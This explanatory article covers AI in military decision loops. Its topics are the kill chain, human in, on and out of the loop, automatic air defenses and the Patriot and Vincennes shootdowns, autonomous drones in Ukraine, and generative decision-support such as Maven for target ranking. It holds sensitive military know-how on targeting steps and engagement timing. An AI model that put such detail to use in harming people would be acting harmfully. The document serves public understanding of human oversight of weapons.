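# Generative AI and Automated Decision Loops in War, and the Pressure to Reduce Human Oversight

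## What a decision loop is and where a human can stand in it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. In headquarters, software sorts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans, and people decide what to do with the results. On the battlefield, some weapons can use onboard sensors and computers to select and strike a target after launch without further instruction. Governments and companies tend to call the safeguard in both settings a "human in the loop", but what that means depends on which loop they are referring to and what the person in it can do.

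### The kill chain

Militaries use the term "kill chain", or "targeting cycle", for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The six steps in the American version are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the wording goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, and "engage" and "assess" came later.

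The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the steps staff would follow against, for example, a truck that carries a ballistic missile, hides in a forest, drives out to fire and drives back. In the "find" step, a surveillance drone picks up a large vehicle on a forest road, in an area that commanders have told their intelligence collectors to watch. At this point the vehicle is only a potential target. In the "fix" step, staff point more sensors at it to confirm that it is a launcher and not a timber truck, and to get a position precise enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the "track" step, sensors keep it in view. If they lose it, staff have to fix it again, and may even have to find it again.

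The fourth step, called "target", involves most of the paperwork. Staff decide what effect they want and match an aircraft and a munition to the launcher. They check the strike against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, and obtain approval. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step. In the next step, "engage", someone confirms that the launcher is hostile and sends the order to a crew, who must receive and understand it. In the last step, "assess", staff use sensors to look at the site again and judge whether the strike worked and whether to recommend another.

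For targets known in advance, this work feeds a daily order that takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. For a moving launcher, staff may have only minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timing of a strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. A sighting of Saddam Hussein was reported at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber was re-routed at 2:48, and the strike had left a crater by 3. Saddam survived, and American troops captured him that December. The U.S. Air Force warns that a compressed cycle raises risk because staff have less time to coordinate. It also notes that when the aircraft that finds a target is armed, the steps can merge and the long approval process can disappear.

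Human judgment therefore enters the chain in several places. The approval comes at the fourth step, but it is only as reliable as the identification at the second. An officer who approves a strike on "the launcher" is usually relying on another person or on software to have identified it correctly.

### Boyd's loop, and loops that close

The kill chain is one side's procedure for one target. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a more general process, the OODA loop, in which every decision-maker repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts against an opponent doing the same. In Boyd's diagram in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation has the most components. It draws on culture, heritage, previous experience, new information and analysis. It feeds action through "implicit guidance" as well as through explicit decisions, so a practiced crew can react without stopping to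 deliberate.

In the launcher example, finding, fixing and tracking are observation, and working out what the launcher is there to do is orientation. Staff decide in the target step and act in the engage step, and the assessment becomes the next observation. The launcher's crew runs its own loop. They hear a drone, judge that someone has spotted them, and drive off. In charts reproduced in Slightly East of New (2010), Boyd recommends operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's cycle, so that the adversary's picture stops matching events. INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, complains that people often reduce this to a rule that the shorter loop always wins. A later section discusses that claim.

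Engineers use "loop" more narrowly. An open-loop system carries out instructions fixed beforehand and does not measure the result. An ordinary artillery shell, for example, goes where the gun sent it. In a closed loop, the system uses sensor data to make decisions, and its actions change what it senses next, without a human having to act in between. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) mentions two old examples. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles steered by matching the terrain below them to stored maps. The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on.

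Both loops are closed, but the Tomahawk's controlled only the route to a destination people had picked, while the Patriot's, in automatic mode, controlled the choice of what to shoot. Calling a weapon "closed-loop" is therefore uninformative unless one also says which decision the loop takes over.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can watch the system and stop it, and out of the loop if they have no role once it starts.

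| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix, track | Looks at the image and accepts or rejects "launcher" | Watches the system's labels and can correct them | Set the search area and target type beforehand |
| Target | Chooses this launcher; without a yes, nothing follows | Watches the system's choice and can veto it | Has no say beyond the preset limits |
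| Engage | Orders the strike | Can abort while time and the data link allow | Cannot call it off |
| Assess | Judges the damage and decides on a second strike | Can stop a second strike | Learns the outcome afterwards, if at all |

The first two positions differ in what happens when the person fails to respond. If that person is asleep, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a system with a human in the loop does not strike, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead as if the human were out of the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an "operator-supervised" weapon, its term for the middle position, as one that lets its operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Operators therefore need enough time to intervene as well as the controls to do so.

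A person can also hold different positions at different steps, and the same hardware can allow several positions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, markets as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

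### Three technologies

"AI" in war refers to different kinds of system, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion. A computer-vision model takes in an image and outputs labels, positions and confidence scores. For example, it might draw a rectangle around an object and label it "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.87. Developers train the model on example images, and it can make mistakes when an object is camouflaged or unlike anything in those images.

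A generative model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, produces text, plans or images from a prompt. Given forty intelligence reports, it can return a summary, a ranked list of targets, or a course of action. A course of action is a proposed plan, such as which aircraft strike which targets and when. The model's mistakes are harder to spot than a misplaced rectangle, since a well-written paragraph may be based on a misread report. When such a model carries out a series of steps and uses other software on its own, people call it an AI agent.

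Control software steers the weapon by comparing where it is heading with where it should be heading and moving fins or rotors to shrink the difference, many times a second. This calculation does not determine whether the object ahead is a launcher or a school bus.

One strike can involve all three, with a language model ranking the launcher first, a vision model picking it out of the drone's video and control software flying the drone into it. But they are mostly used in different places, and for now generative AI matters mainly in headquarters. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, observe in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that autonomy in weapons often rests on older AI methods or computer vision. A computer aboard a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They think it is not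 yet clear what large language models would add there, and that showing the weapon works would take considerably more testing.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

The headquarters software is called a decision-support system. It gathers data and recommends actions to a person who formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of AI-based versions: taking in data, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, sharing a common body of knowledge, connecting to existing systems, and automating steps in carrying out a decision. The last function goes beyond advice, since the software may write the order and send it to the unit once an officer approves the action.

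The U.S. Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. "Operator" here means a person, as Sari (2026) points out in a legal paper on target selection. A semi-autonomous weapon differs mainly in who selects the target, because it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. Within that limit, a semi-autonomous weapon may do a great deal by itself, including detecting and tracking objects, timing the shot and homing in on the target.

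The directive applies only to weapon systems, so the senior review it requires for many new autonomous weapons does not apply to a program that only ranks targets. Horowitz and Kahn make the same distinction in their Council on Foreign Relations article. They separate the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Decision-support systems belong to the second stage and weapons to the third.

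The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been drafting in Geneva, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It covers these weapons even if a human set the parameters of the target.

### Three hard cases

A land mine needs no AI. A soldier arms it and leaves, and weeks later a weight on the pressure plate sets it off. Nobody approves the explosion or can stop it, so the human is entirely out of the loop, though it is barely a loop because the mine senses once and acts once. Whether the mine "selects" anything is arguable, since a pressure plate responds to a soldier and a farmer alike, and the U.S. Department of Defense avoids the question by leaving mines out of the directive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working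 Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is how an anti-personnel mine works. The ICRC's main fear is that such weapons will hit civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and this applies to weapons triggered by a pressure plate as well as those that use a camera.

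Suppose instead that a drone's operator watches the video, marks the launcher and confirms, and the drone then follows the marked vehicle by itself. In the Ukrainian version, which Horowitz describes on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the weapon continues to its target even if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometer. For the remaining seconds of flight, the loop is closed and nobody can call the drone back, even if a bus pulls up beside the launcher. The drone is still semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person selected the target.

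That classification depends partly on how crews use the weapon. The directive also counts some homing munitions that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, if crews use tactics that make it likely that the chosen target will be the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. Horowitz mentions that a drone of this kind may carry a library of target types it is allowed to hit. If it loses the marked launcher and homes in on another vehicle from the library, it strikes a target the operator didn't choose. Just Security raises a similar problem about a swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

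The Geneva group's chair took a firmer line in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, and that limiting it to a class of targets does not exclude it if the system itself chooses within that class. A drone that can choose from its library could therefore count as autonomous in Geneva while its operators treat it as semi-autonomous under American rules.

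In the third case, an officer asks a chatbot to read the night's reports and rank suspected launcher sites. It returns sixty. The officer has an hour, approves all sixty, and the orders go out to aircrews. This is not an autonomous weapon system by the American definition, and the Geneva wording does not fit it either, because the program fires nothing and a person approved every target before any crew engaged it. Formally, the officer is in the loop, at the step where the kill chain calls for approval.

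But the officer approved all sixty sites proposed, so aircraft would have struck the same places without the officer. A minute per site is hardly enough time to open the imagery, so if the model mistook a fuel truck for a launcher, the officer probably approved the strike anyway. The drone operator gave up more of the physical act, including the power to abort, but had more influence on what was hit. The operator looked at one vehicle and chose it, and a different choice would have meant a different strike. A glossary by American experts, published by Brookings (2024), defines "meaningful human control" as including informed, conscious decisions and enough information to judge whether an action is lawful. The drone operator could plausibly meet that standard, but it is hard to see how the officer could.

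David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. In this example, the chatbot nominally supports the kill chain but comes close to controlling it.

A perfect approval rate does not prove that the officer was useless. The list may have been good, analysts may have checked each site beforehand, and a lawyer or pilot may still object later, though a drone operator with four seconds of grainy video may not be deciding much either. The officer's oversight is nominal without the time, information and freedom to remove a bad entry. A headquarters could test for these in an exercise by planting a few false sites in the list and counting how many the officer removes.

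## Weapons that sense, decide and act by themselves

Unlike the officer with sixty launcher sites, a crew whose ship is under missile attack usually can't ask for more time, so navies built closed loops for air defense decades before anyone put a target-tracking camera on a small drone.

### The engagement loop

The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that is a ship's last defense against missiles, runs the whole decision loop in one machine. The US Navy describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them, by itself.

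The radar sweeps the sky, and software joins successive echoes into a "track", a record of one object's position, speed and heading. The software then classifies the track. A small, fast object heading straight for the ship looks like a missile, while a slow one flying past does not. The software also checks the track against limits the crew set beforehand, such as a minimum speed or a sector where the gun may not fire. If the track passes, the gun fires. The radar follows both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the software shifts the aim to close the gap between them. When the target breaks up, the gun stops and the search resumes. The crew decides when to switch on automatic mode and can stop the gun from firing.

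Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, works through similar steps at longer range. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* puts the radar's capacity at more than 100 tracks. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, operators select the weapon while software calculates the timing and the intercept point, but in automatic mode the software selects the weapon too. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, Ousborne argued in 1993 that operators should manage such systems through "preestablished doctrine" rather than try to react to each missile in real time. This doctrine is a set of rules in the computer, such as a rule to engage any inbound track that exceeds a certain speed and does not identify itself as friendly. The crew exercises its judgment when it writes the rule, perhaps days before the missile appears.

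*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) lists the limits that American designers have put on weapons that choose their own targets. The weapon attacks only the target types in its approved library, and people set the area it may search and for how long. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, gives the example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. Mistakes were unlikely in that location, so the software did not have to distinguish targets very precisely, but air defense crews have not had that advantage.

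### The time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve hides a distant, low-flying missile. The distance in kilometers at which a radar can first see an object is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in meters. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) puts the altitude of sea-skimming missiles at 2 to 5 meters. For a radar 20 meters above the water and a missile at 4 meters, the formula gives about 27 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 90 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 meters per second covers it in 27 seconds.

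The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 600 meters per second, the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 3 km away, and it takes 5 seconds to see whether a shot worked.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sight to impact | 90 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Latest launch that still works | 75 seconds after first sight | 19 seconds |
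| Latest first launch that leaves time to check and fire again | 60 seconds | No such time |

An officer who takes 15 seconds to approve a launch uses a fifth of the available time against the slow missile and about four-fifths against the fast one. Against the fast missile, the ship cannot fire, check whether it hit, and fire again, even if it launches the moment the missile appears. The National Research Council describes the same progression, in which a defense with less and less time goes from shoot-look-shoot to two shots at once, then to a single shot, and finally to none.

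These figures depend on the radar's height. The council notes that raising the radar extends its horizon. By the same formula, an aircraft's radar at 3,000 meters could detect the missile from about 230 km, or almost four minutes away at the higher speed, though it would detect a missile with a small radar echo later than that. A navy that wants a person to have time to decide can therefore gain some of that time with better sensors.

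### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, runs a similar loop from trucks. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

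As the Tornado descended toward its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 to 23, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several faults combined. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The jet's transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic "friend or foe" query, had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software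 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement.

Eleven days later, a battery in central Iraq mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and notified a command center, which labeled the jet's path a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The command center ordered two launches. The crews treated the reports as independent confirmation, though similar equipment tracking the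 same jet could easily make the same error.

In both cases the software identified the target and people gave the order to fire, so the loop was not fully automated. But the identification largely decided the outcome. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and a poor match for the war. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but only nine missiles arrived, amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

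Those numbers matter more than any single fault. Two friendly aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights is about one error per 20,000 flights, but real missiles were so rare that these two errors made up 18 percent of American engagements. The same system would have looked almost faultless in a raid of several hundred missiles with few friendly aircraft nearby. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor guide to its safety in war unless the testers know how many non-targets it will see for each real target.

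The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley, an Army researcher who investigated the shootdowns, traces them to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Hawley calls the root cause "undisciplined automation": designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing whether a person could do it.

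### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's tapes show that its systems correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily. But a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending toward the ship and gaining speed.

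The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. A crewman queried its transponder and received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, because the crewman had left the query pointed there instead of moving it with the airliner. Once the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that belief. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The ship's large display could not show altitude.

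Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain, who was mostly watching the gunboats, knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes and had less than a minute to make the final choice.

Two senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone decided the outcome, since the aircraft was closing on the ship and did not answer warnings.

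Work cites the shootdown of Flight 655 in favor of automation, arguing that software that combined and processed the data better might have prevented it. A display that flagged the contradiction between the spoken reports and the radar might well have done so, but such a display is different from letting the computer fire. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and a rule to engage unidentified aircraft that approached without answering would also have applied to Flight 655. The Patriot crews trusted their software too much and the Vincennes crew did not look at theirs, so the two cases don't support a general rule that either people or machines should make the final decision.

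More recent equipment has not removed the problem. On December 22, 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for anti-ship missiles. Task & Purpose reports that the ship fired at two and hit one, and that Navy investigators called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), word of possible friendly fire spread over the next few minutes, but no orders followed. A human on the loop helps only if someone uses the power to stop it. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) recounts that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, though that alone doesn't show that automation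 was at fault.

### From a marked target to a search area

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close ground combat. Ramos points out that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The contrast is fair, although the sky over Iraq in 2003 was cluttered too. Drones bring the engagement loop into close ground combat in stages, each of which hands different decisions to the machine.

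Terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a vehicle its operator has already marked, leaves the least to software. The radio link may fail because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. The software therefore stores the marked part of the image, finds the closest match in each new video frame, and steers to keep that match centered. It doesn't need to recognize a tank, because a person has picked the object. If the operator marks the vehicle from a kilometer away, a drone flying at 100 km/h hits it about 36 seconds after that decision. If smoke hides the vehicle, the tracker can switch to something that looks similar.

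In target search, the weapon selects the specific target. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes target-recognition software, still in development, that lets operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may search for them. The software has to recognize a tank by itself, and it may find one many minutes after the operator's decision.

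After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to find missile launchers that moved after firing. Work writes that it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

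Simple arithmetic supports that fear. Suppose the box holds one launcher and 400 other vehicles, and the software mistakes one in 200 of those for a launcher. It will flag two false launchers. If the box doubles in size and takes in 800 other vehicles, the software will flag four, still with only one real launcher to find. A longer search has a similar effect because new vehicles keep driving through. A data link would let a person check each candidate, but Work notes that it adds cost and gives the enemy something to attack. The link is also most likely to fail under jamming, and jamming is a main reason for wanting autonomy.

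In a swarm, strictly defined, drones share what they see and divide the tasks among themselves, so software decides which drone attacks which target and when. People often use the word more loosely for any large number of drones, even if each has its own pilot. In a true swarm, one human approval can cover many strikes. According to Work, this coordination should save munitions, because drones that know what the others have hit can avoid hitting it again. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one drone labels a bus as a launcher and the others accept the label, the swarm makes the same kind of error as the two Patriot batteries.

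### What Ukraine and Russia have used

Terminal guidance is the best documented of these steps. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures are estimates rather than trial results, and conditions vary widely along the front. A gain that large would still explain the demand, because a unit would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Bondar put Ukraine's 2024 purchases of AI-enabled drones at about 10,000, equal to half of one percent of the roughly two million drones of all kinds that its industry built that year.

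Orders then grew, and in July 2025 Auterion, an American drone software company, announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. The announcement does not establish how many kits reached the front or how often crews used them.

There is less evidence of weapons finding their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself, and that Russia was using it around Sumy in northeastern Ukraine. The agency had examined the drone's parts, which included a small Nvidia computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. But the agency is not a neutral source, because Ukraine is at war with Russia, and no one can tell from the parts how often the drone chose a target that no person had picked.

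Ukraine uses drone swarms, but they are much smaller than the swarms of hundreds that are advertised. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones calculated the route and when to strike. The autonomous drones that Ukraine and Russia have demonstrably fielded in large numbers only finish attacks that a person began.

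### Two slower loops

Engagement loops run in seconds. Two others take days or months, and they affect human review in different ways.

In a campaign, staff strike a target, assess the damage and decide whether to strike again, and the results feed into the next day's target list. Software can do much of this work by comparing images from before and after the strike, marking the target as destroyed or intact, and putting intact targets back on the list. A person has time to review each round, but can easily check the wrong thing. Suppose an old report describes a warehouse as a missile store, and the first bomb misses. The software detects an intact roof and recommends a second strike. Staff assessing the damage have to check whether the bomb destroyed the building, but not whether it ever held missiles. Each round therefore repeats the original identification unless staff deliberately reopen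 it. A direct hit with no secondary explosion would be a good reason to do so, since a store full of missiles would probably have produced one.

In a learning loop, the software itself changes. Drones record video, people label the objects in it, engineers retrain the recognition model, and crews load the new version. The opponent then changes its camouflage and the process starts again. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage by December 2024, its founder told Reuters. Developers can also use simulations, which produce rare situations cheaply but contain only what their designers thought to include.

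With these weapons, a person reviews each version of the software instead of each attack, and approving a version covers every attack it later makes. The reviewer has to know where the training data came from. Footage from attack drones mostly shows what crews chose to attack. If labelers record every vehicle that was hit as a correct target, the model learns the crews' mistakes as correct choices. An update can also improve recognition of tanks in snow but worsen recognition of tractors in mud, so testers need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. Weekly updates don't leave enough time for all of these tests, so a headquarters that wants them has to decide which tests to skip.

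Warnings from early tests of the Patriot led to no adequate fix. The Army developed a new software version to address many of the failings, but only after the shootdowns. Hawley's team joined the new version's operational test to evaluate how crews worked with it. Faster retraining would not have helped much while nobody acted on the test results.

### The American push for more

The Pentagon has tried for several years to buy autonomous weapons in bulk. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that officials promised humans would always be in control, while outside experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to turn humans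 into supervisors. The planned size of the fleet is another reason to expect this, because training a pilot for each of thousands of drones would save little labor. Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones, not thousands, by its deadline in August 2025.

The effort has since moved to larger organizations. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 included a swarm project called Swarm Forge. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On September 30, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programs.

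*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets the command's schedule. Officials were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by December 4 and confer with Congress by December 31 on the command's powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a military service. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1. The memo defines the command's mission as integrating forces and industry, building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, adapting them, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the drones used against them.

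A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

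## Generative AI in intelligence, planning and target selection

Armed forces use generative models to help staff read reports, choose targets and match weapons to them. A drone can follow a marked vehicle or search a kill box without a language model. The earlier example of an officer approving sixty launcher sites in an hour was hypothetical, but the American military has software that could produce such a list, and more than 100,000 people use it.

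### What the software does

The Pentagon turned to AI partly because its analysts had more data than they could look at. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven from its start in 2017, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and about 3 percent analyzing it.

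Project Maven began with computer vision for drone video. Its best-known product is Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built mainly by Palantir, which most people also call Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco used Maven as the starting point for the six functions of such systems described earlier. Only some of those functions involve a generative model.

| Function | What Maven does | Main technology |
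|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents | Data-integration software |
| Generate | Puts boxes around possible targets in images | Computer vision |
| Generate | Answers questions, finds patterns in reports and detections, proposes courses of action | Generative model |
| Generate | Ranks the aircraft or artillery that could make a strike | Recommendation algorithm |
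| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and tools | Conventional software, with a generative model for some tools |
| Share | Prepares intelligence for release to allies | Conventional software, with a generative model to look up release rules |
| Interface | Exchanges data with the Army's artillery control system | Conventional software |
| Automate | Sends the target and the fire order after a person approves | Conventional software |

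A strike on a missile launcher in a forest might go through Maven as follows. A vision model puts a yellow box around a large vehicle in drone video, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. The analyst types a question, such as whether launchers have used a nearby road before, and a language model answers it from stored reports and earlier detections. Once staff have accepted the vehicle as a target, an algorithm compares the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one and approves the strike. Maven sends the location and the order directly to the artillery's computers, so staff do not have to retype them and risk making mistakes.

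The language model cannot answer the analyst's question about last night's reports on its own, because its developers trained it on text collected months or years earlier. The usual solution is retrieval, in which software splits the reports into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt. The model then writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time.

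Suppose forty passages mention the road and the software gives the model only the ten closest matches. If the eleventh says the launcher left yesterday, the answer will be wrong even though it accurately reflects the ten passages, so an analyst who checks it against them will find no mistake.

Staff can ask the model to rank targets by adding the commander's priorities to the prompt, or to propose a course of action by adding the available aircraft, weapons and tankers. The model can also pass parts of the job to other software. It should use a route planner for fuel and distance, because a language model may give plausible figures without calculating them.

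Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. He said the models can also search thousands of computer vision detections for patterns over time. An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. That official is the only source for the implied fifty-fold increase.

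Maven's model has been Anthropic's Claude, the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. A dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, covered in a later section, has put that arrangement in doubt.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, recounts that American special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version of the software in 2017 because they found it useless. During a later raid, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

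The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven for targeting in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the test "did not go especially well". By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, the corps used it to find possible targets and pass their locations to Ukrainian forces. The corps shared 70 locations on some days and 267 on the busiest.

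Maven's reputation rests largely on exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had relied on more than 2,000. However, this compares exercises with a war. Computers and networks also improved over the twenty years in between, so Maven is not the only reason fewer people were needed.

CSIS says Maven speeds up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigor. Cukor's estimate gives some reason to doubt this. If staff in 2003 spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, 2,000 people did the work of 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 that never has to collect data can do a third as much. Vision models make up part of the gap by counting vehicles and people, which analysts used to do by eye. Quicker judgments probably make up some of the rest. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept.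 Accept." to describe to Manson how it felt to agree with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had raised demand. NATO bought its own version in 2025. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines opened Maven to all their commands in October. Other armed forces have systems for similar work, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

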